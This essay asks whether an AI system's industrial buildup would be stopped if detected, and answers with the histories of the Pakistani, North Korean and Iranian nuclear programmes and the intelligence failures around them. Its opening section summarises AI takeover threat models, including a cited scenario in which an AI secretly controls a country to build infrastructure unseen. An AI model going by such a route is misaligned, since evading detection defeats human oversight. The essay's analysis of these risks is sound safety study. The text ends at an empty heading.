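# Seen but Not Stopped: Nuclear Programmes in Pakistan, North Korea and Iran as a Precedent for AI Industrial Buildups

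## The question and the basics of a nuclear weapons programme

Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that an AI system acting against human interests would first need its own physical industry, including power plants, mines, chip factories and robots to run them. Such a buildup of plants, equipment and staff would take years and be hard to hide, they argue, so people would see it and stop it. Nuclear weapons programmes offer a historical test of the last step, that people who see a buildup will stop it. Pakistan, North Korea and Iran each spent years building large plants that could make the material for a bomb. Foreign governments knew about the plants for much of that time, but Pakistan and North Korea still got the bomb.

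In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, described the industry AIs would need to survive without people. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and supporting machinery that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It would have to keep the power on, mine quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. AIs that killed everyone before reaching that point would also be killing themselves, and Cotra suggests that people could watch for an AI taking steps towards it. An essay on the LessWrong forum, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, says that a conventional robotic infrastructure would be "visible and attacked before completion", but then sketches a way round this, in which an AI secretly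 controls one country and builds there. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity, including the ability to get people's help and hide its actions for long enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute the premise in the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under the heading *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, they reply that an AI could simply use the machines people have already built. The timing is also disputed. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. The nuclear record is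 relevant to what governments do once they have seen the construction, but it cannot settle either dispute.

"People would see it and stop it" sounds like one event. It is at least four, and the claim needs all of them:

1. Outsiders see the buildup. Detection is the point at which an outside government has evidence that a buildup exists.
2. They judge it dangerous. Analysts can agree about what a photograph shows and still disagree about what the plant is for.
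3. Someone able to act decides to do so. An intervention is any outside action meant to stop or delay a buildup, whether sanctions, export controls, a deal, sabotage or an attack. An attack on a capability that does not yet exist is a preventive strike.
4. The action works, in that it ends the buildup or delays it for long enough to matter.

If each link had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about two times in three. This estimate is rough, because a buildup goes on for years and a government that lets one chance pass may get another. But delay uses up warning time, which is the time between detection and the point at which the buildup delivers its capability. The argument over the evidence, the decision and the action must all fit within that time.

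### After detection, what?

In 1960 the nuclear powers were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and much of the debate was about whether instruments could detect a secret explosion. Fred Charles Iklé, a strategist at RAND who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought this left out the harder problem of how to respond once a violation was detected. In a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he examined the idea that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if he fears consequences that outweigh his gains. He put the case to a wider public in *After Detection – What?*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961.

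In Iklé's account, a government thinking of breaking an agreement considers both whether others will catch it and how they will respond. If it believes it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", it can go ahead even when detection is nearly certain.

The reasoning fits into a line of algebra. Let G be what the violator gains if nobody responds, and L the further loss that a response inflicts, on top of wiping out the gain. Let p be the chance of detection and r the chance that detection leads to an effective response. Breaking the agreement pays whenever

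(1 − pr) × G > pr × L

Better satellites and more inspectors raise p, the chance of detection. Even when detection is certain, the outcome depends on r, the chance of a response, and L, the violator's loss if one comes. Suppose a response would leave the violator with a loss three times as large as the gain from an unpunished violation. The violator then expects to gain from cheating if it puts the chance of a response below one in four.

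Iklé also went through the responses one by one, as Brad Roberts, then an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001). Iklé expected little of world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and would be hard to keep up because the injured government might care more about its long-term policies than about punishing an evasion already accomplished. Among military responses, he separated "restorative" measures, which put the military balance back where it would have been without the agreement, from punitive ones, which go further. Restorative measures deter badly because a violator who gets caught is no worse off than before and one who escapes is ahead, or as Iklé put it, "heads you lose, tails we're even".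 In the algebra, L is then zero, so a violator can expect to gain from cheating unless a response is certain.

Punitive measures deter better, but they also harm the country that imposes them. Iklé wrote of a "double sacrifice", a heavier defence burden and the risk of a faster arms race. A violator that doubts its opponents will accept that sacrifice has little reason to stop. The same applies to states that break no treaty, since they too must guess what others will tolerate.

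By the time Roberts returned to the question, governments had set up many rules and institutions for dealing with violations. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures since Iklé wrote. Several treaties had their own inspectors or commissions, and the UN Security Council had the final say on serious breaches. In 1992 its five permanent members declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to peace, wording that can justify force. Even so, Roberts found few cases in which anyone had brought a determined violator back into compliance without a change of regime.

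Roberts explains this partly by noting that when a treaty has many members, a violation threatens some of them more than others. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in a North Korean bomb, which threatens South Korea and Japan, and East Asian governments cared just as little about Iraq. The United States had also damaged its credibility with accusations it could not back up, such as its claim in the 1980s that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. Allies may also doubt American evidence, Roberts adds, because they find disputing it more convenient than acting on it. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed on the restraint they wanted, but the United States found almost no support for economic penalties.

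Roberts treated Iraq and North Korea as the two great failures of enforcement, but later events supported him only on North Korea, which tested a weapon in 2006. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American investigators concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. An outside government can therefore also make the opposite mistake of acting against a buildup that no longer exists, and fear of doing so gives the next government a reason to hesitate.

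### Two routes to the material

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs naturally in usable form or is sold openly, so a state that wants either material generally has to build an industry to make it.

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (a form of the element with its own atomic mass) that readily sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent; highly enriched uranium starts at 20 per cent, and weapons-grade is about 90 per cent. Because the isotopes are chemically almost identical, a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass. Workers turn purified uranium into a gas and feed it into centrifuges, cylinders that spin so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall.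 One centrifuge does little enrichment, so a plant connects hundreds or thousands of them in groups called cascades.

A state that enriches uranium with centrifuges needs a supply of uranium, a plant to convert it to gas, a workshop that can make centrifuges, a hall to put them in and steady electricity. The centrifuges need very strong materials, precise bearings, vacuum equipment and special power supplies. Few firms in the world make such parts, so export controls concentrate on them and foreign purchases can reveal a programme. The hall is less conspicuous, because a centrifuge plant can fit inside an ordinary industrial building or under a mountain. It also uses a small fraction of the electricity needed for gaseous diffusion, an older method that forces the gas through porous barriers. Early American enrichment plants used diffusion, and they were enormous buildings that used as much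 power as a city.

Most of the work of enrichment also comes at the beginning. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Removing 825 of the other atoms raises the uranium-235 share to 4 per cent. Removing 140 more raises it to 20 per cent, and removing about 27 more raises it to 90 per cent. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but a plant that makes reactor fuel has still done more than half the work of making weapons-grade uranium from the same ore.

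Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, so this route requires a reactor and a factory for its fuel. A reactor that runs on natural uranium also needs very pure graphite or heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) to slow the neutrons down. Once the fuel has spent long enough in the reactor, operators remove it, let it cool and move it to a reprocessing plant, which chemically separates the plutonium from the used fuel. The chemistry is well known, but reprocessing is difficult because the radioactivity forces staff to work by remote control behind thick shielding. A running reactor gives off heat that satellites can detect, and reprocessing releases a telltale gas, krypton-85, so outsiders usually find a plutonium programme easier to watch than a hall of centrifuges.

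On either route, the material generally takes longer to obtain than most other parts of a weapon. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, spent more than 80 per cent of its roughly $2 billion at Oak Ridge and Hanford, where the material was made, and about 4 per cent at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Design work needs a modest staff and a few buildings, and it can continue out of sight while the plants are being built. Production can start only once the plants are ready, and it increases slowly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly the amount that could be enough for one bomb. A small reactor produces only a few kilograms of plutonium a year, and engineers can spend years getting a first set of cascades to run reliably.

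Producing fissile material is the slowest and largest part of a nuclear weapons programme, and the one most dependent on foreign components. This gives outside governments a chance to intervene, and most attempts to stop a state from building a bomb have tried to keep it from getting the material.

### The treaty and the inspectors

These plants also have peaceful uses, which international law permits. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a nuclear device before 1967, count as nuclear-weapon states and promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, Article IV preserves an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

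The treaty does not ban enrichment or reprocessing, and it does not limit the level of enrichment. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have all run enrichment plants as members without nuclear weapons. Such members must accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The state declares its plants and stocks, and inspectors measure the material, compare it with the state's records, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. A further, voluntary agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider access to places that a state has not declared.

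Safeguards help detect violations but cannot physically stop them. If the figures do not add up, or a state shuts the inspectors out, the agency's board can report the state to the Security Council. Iklé's question of what happens after detection arises at this point.

A lawful plant also makes the danger harder to judge. A state can declare its centrifuges, admit inspectors, enrich uranium to reactor levels, train its engineers and stop there. Political scientists call it hedging when a state builds the ability to make a weapon without deciding to make one. Foreign governments can watch every step and still disagree about the state's intentions. A member can also leave the treaty on three months' notice and keep its plants. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Pakistan, like India and Israel, never joined, so its enrichment plant did not violate the treaty and treaty inspectors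 had no right to enter it.

### The three cases

The word "unstopped" fits Pakistan and North Korea, which both tested nuclear weapons, but not Iran, which Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 and again in the war that began in February 2026.

The 2025 bombing campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except possibly one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the Isfahan plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in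 2025, and that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling".

| Country | First detection of the main plant | First test or present status | Main interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Late 1970s (enrichment plant at Kahuta) | First test in May 1998 | Pressure on France to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant; export controls; cuts in US aid in 1979 and 1990 |
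| North Korea | Early 1980s (reactor at Yongbyon) | First test in October 2006 | 1994 deal that froze plutonium production; later negotiations; UN sanctions from 2006 |
| Iran | 2002 (enrichment plant at Natanz) | No known test; known enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged; one declared plant never inspected | Sanctions; sabotage; 2015 deal that limited enrichment; Israeli and US bombing in June 2025; war from February 2026 |

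## What intelligence agencies saw, and when

An outside government that has seen a nuclear programme may know that a site exists, what the site is for, or how soon it will yield enough material for a bomb. It can learn these things years apart and in any order. Western governments worked out from Pakistan's purchases that it wanted to enrich uranium before they found the plant. In Iran, they watched tunnels for several years before they were sure what would go inside. The length of the warning therefore depends on which of the three counts as detection.

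### Pakistan: analysts watched the wrong route

In 1972, after Pakistan lost a war with India, President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons. The next year his government began negotiating with a French firm for a reprocessing plant. American intelligence apparently did not seriously examine the prospect of a Pakistani bomb until India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified documents. That August, analysts estimated that Pakistan would have no weapon before 1980, and would need extensive foreign help even then. In December 1975 they changed the earliest date to 1978, if Pakistan got a reprocessing plant.

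Both estimates assumed that a Pakistani bomb would use plutonium. That was reasonable, since plutonium is central to modern arsenals, but analysts had made the same assumption about China, which surprised them in 1964 by testing a uranium bomb. The 1974 analysts did consider secret centrifuge plants, and thought it "highly unlikely" that a country could attempt one "without our getting some indications of it". They were right, but they did not discuss whether the indications might come too late.

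The first indications came in 1975. Pakistan had approached the firm Emerson about buying inverters, which supply the high, steady-frequency electricity that centrifuges need. Dutch and British officials discussed the approach that October at a meeting on security at URENCO, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. A British letter summarised in Nonpro Archive's *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023) explains why nobody proposed further action. The inverter was an unclassified model, so it gave no reason to suspect a leak from the Netherlands. Inverters also have many non-nuclear uses, and officials did not yet regard Pakistan as a "sensitive" country.

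According to the Nuclear Museum, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole URENCO's centrifuge designs in the Netherlands and in 1976 took charge of the laboratories at Kahuta. Pakistan bought inverters from Emerson in 1977 and then tried to buy more. By the time the British acted, Khan's team had what it needed, and it soon learned to copy the inverters.

On 26 April 1978 CIA analysts wrote that "even a very crude Pakistani nuclear device is probably many years away". They pointed to Pakistan's weak science, lack of money, fear of India and unsettled politics. They expected the odds of any explosive programme to fall sharply if France cancelled the reprocessing plant, because a crude home-made substitute could take five years. Their study did not examine enrichment. The Nation's *Pakistan's Bomb* quotes a letter that Khan wrote to a friend in Canada less than six weeks later, on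 4 June, saying that his centrifuges had given "the right product" for the first time.

Later that year British customs officials noticed a pattern of suspicious purchases. By 6 October Joseph Nye of the State Department was telling Senator John Glenn that Pakistan seemed to be trying to acquire its own centrifuge plant. A November cable in the Wilson Center archive summarises a secret British paper that linked the piecemeal inverter orders to a plant for weapons-grade uranium. In December the US intelligence officer for proliferation reported that the purchasing network was more extensive and sophisticated than analysts had thought.

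In January 1979 American analysts judged that Pakistan might already have obtained the main parts it had been missing for a centrifuge plant. They expected it to have enough plutonium for one device by 1982 and thought it could test a uranium weapon by 1983, although 1984 was "more likely". The United States also had satellite photographs of Kahuta, which its ambassador, by his own later account, showed to Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, on 24 January. In June an American official, Robert Gallucci, drove up to the site and took pictures, telling the guards he was on a picnic. The head of the IAEA was shocked when he saw the evidence that such large facilities were already standing.

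The United States learned of Pakistan's nuclear programme in stages, as Burr (2019) describes in *Maintain Impediments*. It first learned of the purchases, then of the plant at Kahuta and eventually of Khan's role, with crucial help from French and British intelligence.

Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by 1983, so the January 1979 estimate was about right. The April 1978 phrase "many years away" was also less wrong than it looks, since five years may count as many. The analysts made a larger mistake about the route, because they had not considered the plant Khan was already building. They thought the obstacles might hold Pakistan back for a decade or longer.

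### Why a centrifuge plant is hard to find

In 1966, long before Khan went to work at Kahuta, American analysts warned that a country could use centrifuges in a plant "built and operated without attracting attention", according to the National Security Archive's *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (2013).

Diffusion plants attract attention because they need so much power. Each stage enriches the uranium so slightly that a plant needs more than a thousand of them to reach weapons grade, and compressors must restore the pressure the gas loses at each barrier. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so the plant needs large cooling systems in addition to heavy power lines. A centrifuge takes little power once it is up to speed, because its rotor spins in a vacuum with very little friction. Modern centrifuges use roughly a fiftieth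 of the electricity that diffusion needs for the same amount of enrichment.

A centrifuge plant that makes one bomb's worth of uranium a year can run on roughly a hundred kilowatts, about as much as a supermarket, and can fit into a building of similar size. North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon can make about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, but it gives off around 20 megawatts of heat, some two hundred times the power the centrifuge plant uses. Satellites can photograph the reactor's cooling tower and its plume of vapour, but only the roof of a centrifuge hall. Agencies therefore find centrifuge plants mostly through foreign purchases, informants, intercepted messages and unexplained construction.

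States have also hidden other kinds of plant for a while. Argentina began a small diffusion plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1978. American intelligence learned of a "secret nuclear facility" there in 1981, but the world found out what it was only when Argentina announced it in November 1983. American agencies also missed the early construction of a North Korean-designed reactor in Syria, as Sokolski (2018) notes in *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking*.

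### North Korea: a visible reactor and a hidden hall

American satellites photographed a reactor under construction at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, in the early 1980s. Its design followed a British type that had made plutonium for weapons, which suggested that North Korea intended to do the same. The reactor began running in 1986. Over the next few years, satellites also photographed a long building that looked like a reprocessing plant, and craters like those left by testing the conventional explosives used in a nuclear bomb.

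Photographs could not show how much plutonium North Korea had separated. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but let inspectors start work only in 1992, when it declared about 90 grams of plutonium from a single run in 1990. The inspectors wiped surfaces inside the reprocessing plant and analysed the dust. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, and reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount in a sample shows when the plant separated the plutonium. The samples pointed to three runs, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste said to be from the same run.

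The inspectors could now be confident that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, but they could not tell whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms. In 1993 American analysts thought it more likely than not that North Korea already had one or two bombs. North Korea first tested one in October 2006, so outsiders could not check that estimate for 13 years.

Enrichment was much harder to follow. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, partly because Pakistan appeared to have supplied it with centrifuge technology. American officials had evidence that North Korea intended to enrich uranium but had not publicly identified a plant. Koch's *Weapons grade* (2010) reports that the political scientist Alexander Montgomery thought the assessment dubious. He noticed that the warnings had become more ominous as relations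 between the United States and North Korea worsened. Some experts also argued that a few centrifuges did not prove a developed programme.

In November 2010 North Korea invited Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to Yongbyon and showed him a hall that, his hosts said, held 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was in a former fuel workshop on the most closely watched nuclear site in the country. Inspectors had been at Yongbyon until April 2009, so workers had installed the machines within about nineteen months. North Korea could hardly have made the centrifuges and learned to run them in that time, which implied earlier work at a site that outsiders had not found.

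### Iran: a known plant with a disputed purpose

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The group described it as a plant for making reactor fuel. That December, private analysts in Washington used commercial satellite photographs to identify it as an enrichment plant. When IAEA officials visited in February 2003, they found a pilot plant with about 160 centrifuges installed, and underground halls with room for about 50,000.

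In September 2009, the leaders of the United States, France and Britain revealed a second Iranian enrichment plant in tunnels under a mountain at Fordow. Iran had sent the IAEA a brief letter about a new plant a few days before. American officials said they had watched the site for several years but became confident about its purpose only that year. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make material for about one bomb a year.

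Inspectors at Natanz could count the centrifuges and measure the uranium, but governments still disagreed about what Iran intended. A government that is hedging may not have made a decision that spies could discover. In a 2007 intelligence estimate, American analysts judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. A footnote explained that this judgement did not cover Iran's declared civil work, including enrichment, but that work was the target of American pressure and UN sanctions. The CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions* recounts how the argument over the estimate's opening words overshadowed the rest of it.

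### How much warning there was

The table measures warning time up to the point when each state had enough material for one bomb, because the material takes longest to obtain. It also shows the time to the first test, when the rest of the world could be sure.

| Programme | Detection | Enough material for one bomb | Warning time | From detection to first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan (uranium) | Autumn 1978 | 1983 | About 5 years | Nearly 20 years |
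| North Korea (plutonium) | Early 1980s | Around 1990, amount uncertain | About 8 years | About 24 years |
| Iran (uranium) | August 2002 | 2022, but only after further enrichment | About 20 years | No known test |

Pakistan's warning time would be about eight years if counted from the inverter approach of 1975. A government can use those extra years only if someone recognises what the approach means. Intervention also lengthened some of the periods. North Korea's 24 years include the reactor freeze that began in 1994, and Iran's 20 include the limits it accepted in 2015.

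A country can also have the material without having a usable weapon. Pakistan barely had one weapon in 1987 and could not deliver one by fighter jet until 1995, according to the National Security Archive. A government that knows when another country will have the material may still misjudge by years when it will have an arsenal.

### Errors in both directions

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme from inspectors and American war planners. Inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material and found nothing seriously wrong, while Iraq was building undeclared enrichment plants. These mainly used electromagnetic separation, a 1940s method that other countries had abandoned and that needs a lot of electricity. American planners began the war with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than twenty. The enrichment plants were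 large, but their size alone had not exposed them.

In October 2002 most American agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. Part of their evidence was an order for aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for ordinary rockets. The specialists were right. The agencies also remembered what they had missed in 1991 and tended to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding things well.

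Montgomery and Adam Mount compared American estimates with the actual progress of 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. They published the finished study in 2014 as *Misestimation*. An earlier version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), reports that the United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. In the count Montgomery presented in 2010, American analysts had overestimated nine of the 16. *Misunderestimation* also found that policy distorted the estimates more than culture, organisations or institutions did.

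Alex Bollfrass of Harvard came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In Good Authority, he described a comparison of American, British, West German and East German intelligence during the Cold War. He calculated that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while the German ones were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. He counts Pakistan and North Korea among the underestimates and treats Iraq in 2003 as a major exception.

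The two studies probably differ partly because they count different things. Montgomery and Mount gave one verdict for each country thought to have tried for a bomb. Bollfrass counted individual estimates, so correct estimates that a country would not build a bomb raised the success rate. A single verdict can also hide errors in opposite directions. American analysts underestimated Pakistan in April 1978, but in July 1982 they thought it could have ten to twenty weapons by the end of 1986. Montgomery's nine overestimates included North Korea, and he presented them a few months before Hecker saw the centrifuges, so at least part of the verdict on North Korea looks doubtful.

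Analysts got better with practice at judging countries' nuclear intentions, as opposed to their progress. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 and finds that nearly 80% of those that could be tested were correct. Most of the mistakes came in the late 1950s. Individual officials still tend to be overconfident. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which covers about 2,000 national security officials, statements they rated 90% likely to be true were true 58% of the time.

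Bollfrass also found that larger and more complex programmes led to more mistakes, which suggests that a big buildup is not easy to judge just because there is more of it to see. Programmes that relied heavily on imports were harder to assess too, even though foreign purchases leave a trail. Stricter IAEA inspections helped, because the presence of inspectors makes nuclear work harder to conceal. Intelligence agencies lost that advantage at Iran's bombed sites after June 2025.

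### Will AI make programmes easier to hide?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the political scientists David Allison and Stephen Herzog model a race between hiding nuclear programmes and finding them. They write that AI could help a state design cascades and replace experts it does not have. Combined with 3D printing, it could also help a state make centrifuge parts at home instead of ordering them abroad. That would remove the kind of evidence that gave Pakistan away. AI can also help detect programmes by searching satellite images and trade records for suspicious patterns. It might have flagged the inverter approach of 1975, although the right officials knew about that approach and decided it was unimportant.

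The model gives hiding a score P and finding a score D, and subtracts one from the other:

Advantage to the hider = P − D

At the start, P is 20 and D is 50. The hiding score follows an S-shaped curve, because commercial AI drives it until physical limits slow it down. The finding score rises in occasional jumps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis. When the scores are equal, the chance of detection is a little over one half. This chance falls quickly as the hiding score rises above the finding score, but never below 10%. States begin secret weapons programmes at a rate of one every 20 years.

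The mildest scenario assumes that AI levels off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, which models have since passed. In the middle scenario, hiding technology doubles about every two years, and in the fastest, every seven months. Allison and Herzog also test a crash programme that improves detection earlier and by more. In another test, up to four times as many states attempt a programme once hiding looks easy. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

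| Growth of AI | Usual detection upgrades | Crash programme | Usual upgrades, more states try | Crash programme, more states try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection works well against slow growth but hardly at all against the fastest growth, unless other states would have joined in. In the fastest scenario, concealment overtakes detection after about 13 months, and the crash programme delays that by only about four months. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then gain more from controlling the technology or giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

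They present the model as a way to organise the argument, not as a forecast. The scores have no natural unit, and the rate at which states try, which largely determines the 33% figure, is partly a judgement. If hiding were ahead of detection from the first day and the chance of detection stayed at its 10% minimum, the expected number of undetected programmes in a decade would be 0.05 × 10 × 0.9 = 0.45, giving a 36% chance of at least one. Some researchers doubt that states will find it easy to fit new technology into a nuclear programme, since many have struggled to do so before. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is already so common that most states will have people who know how to use it.

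## Pakistan: other aims came before stopping the bomb

American officials pieced together Pakistan's enrichment effort in the autumn of 1978. They had already pressed France to cancel one plant, and they now lobbied other suppliers, cut off aid and discussed what they might offer Pakistan in exchange for restraint. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, American aid to the Afghan resistance went through Pakistan. For the next ten years the United States objected to the enrichment plant but supplied arms to Pakistan's government.

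### The French reprocessing plant

The United States first tried to stop the reprocessing plant that Pakistan had ordered from France. In April 1977 Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, suggested offering Pakistan fighter aircraft, economic aid, a guaranteed supply of reactor fuel and help in paying for a French power reactor if it gave up the plant. President Jimmy Carter doubted most of the package, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. In July the Pakistani army overthrew Prime Minister Bhutto, and in September the Carter administration stopped development aid without announcing it. US law, under the Glenn amendment, barred aid to countries that imported reprocessing technology.

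France meanwhile tested Pakistan's intentions by offering to alter the plant to produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium that nobody could use in a weapon. When General Zia refused, French officials concluded that he wanted a bomb, and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing cancelled the sale. American officials learned of the decision in May 1978 and Pakistan announced it in August. Pakistan tried to finish the plant alone, but the building stood empty for decades.

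This was a success, and France gave up a valuable contract to achieve it. The cancellation closed the plutonium route, but by the time Pakistan announced it, Khan's centrifuges had enriched their first uranium. On 2 October 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told Pakistan's foreign minister, Agha Shahi, that aid could resume on the assumption that Pakistan had "no intention of developing a nuclear capability". Agreements worth $37 million were ready to sign, with $40 million of food aid to follow. Four days later, Joseph Nye gave Senator Glenn the briefing on the centrifuge purchases.

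### Lobbying the suppliers

No single government could block the purchase of the enrichment plant, because Khan's agents were buying the parts from firms in several countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, listed goods that members should sell only under safeguards. The list covered equipment made specifically for nuclear use, so it left out inverters and much else that a centrifuge plant needs.

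In November 1978 Britain asked other members to control inverters, and the United States sent 12 governments a formal diplomatic request (a demarche) about Pakistan's purchases. American diplomats sent about 300 of these requests over the next three years, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*. They hoped to exploit Pakistan's shortage of engineers by forcing it to make parts at home. The requests stopped a Swiss sale of centrifuge rotors and a French sale of bellows, the flexible joints in a rotor, though 1,000 bellows had already gone through.

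European governments agreed the problem was serious, but many were slow to act. A West German diplomat said his country's controls were "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already bought important equipment there. West Germany stopped exports of inverters and other parts only after a series of demarches. British officials suspected that Sweden would not extend its controls without more specific information. The Americans were also afraid to approach some possible suppliers, including Israel, South Korea and Taiwan, because those suppliers might tell Pakistan.

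Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy on nuclear proliferation, toured Western Europe in November 1979 to ask for a tougher line on Pakistan and found "little enthusiasm". The French thought they had done enough by cancelling the reprocessing plant. The West Germans would not commit themselves, the Dutch wanted time to think, and the British said the solution lay with India. The Chinese premier had recently visited Europe and advised against treating Pakistan harshly because it was helping to contain the Soviet Union.

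The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency claimed in 1981 that the campaign had delayed enrichment by two years. The agency was judging its own work, and it is uncertain when Pakistan had enough uranium for a bomb. If it did by 1983, it was roughly on the schedule American analysts had predicted in January 1979, when they thought controls would complicate the programme only "marginally". But in August 1984 a senior intelligence officer wrote that Pakistan was still at least two years away from a significant quantity. If he was right, the claim of a two-year delay looks reasonable.

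Meanwhile, China was supplying some of what the campaign was meant to withhold. Mao Zedong and Bhutto agreed on nuclear cooperation in 1976, according to Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation based partly on Khan's own account. China eventually gave Pakistan a weapon design, uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges enrich) and 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. If that uranium was weapons-grade, it was nearly enough for two bombs by the IAEA's measure. In return, Pakistan helped China build an enrichment plant at Hanzhong. In November 1978 the State Department did not believe China would help Pakistan get the bomb and was considering asking China for support against the programme.

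### The aid cutoff of 1979

The Symington amendment of 1976 barred aid to countries that imported enrichment technology without full safeguards. By January 1979 the evidence against Pakistan was strong, but senior officials did not want to apply the law. The Shah of Iran had just fled, and communists had seized power in Afghanistan the year before. Officials feared that Pakistan might collapse next and considered asking Congress to loosen the amendment.

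In March, Christopher flew to Pakistan and warned Zia that he could lose American aid. Zia and Shahi neither denied the programme nor agreed to stop it. During the talks Christopher asked an aide whether he would want nuclear weapons if he were president of Pakistan, and the aide said he would, but that he would be acting irrationally.

Two assistant secretaries of state proposed a $290 million package of military and economic aid to ease Pakistan's fear of India. A colleague called the proposal an "audacious buy-off". Their superiors rejected it, partly because Congress would never pay a country that was so plainly building a bomb. The American ambassador thought only a security guarantee against India could change Pakistan's mind. Smith wanted an all-out campaign to turn world opinion against the programme, including approaches to China and the Soviet Union. A White House committee chose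 quieter measures, such as tighter export controls and letters to allied leaders, and decided that any aid cut should go no further than the law required.

By then the State Department's lawyer had found "convincing evidence" of a violation, and the administration announced the cutoff on 6 April. Pakistan kept building. American diplomats then offered to resume aid if it limited enrichment to research and accepted safeguards on reprocessing, but that also failed. They tried to interest India in a joint agreement on nuclear restraint, but Prime Minister Morarji Desai rejected it.

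In a March 1979 paper, the officials who designed these measures rated the prospects of any approach as "poor". By June, six months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the State Department no longer thought it could reverse the construction of the enrichment plant. It had "reached a dead end", in the words of a cable described in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Over the summer it settled on the smaller aims of keeping Pakistan from testing a bomb or passing the technology to others.

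### Afghanistan and the waiver
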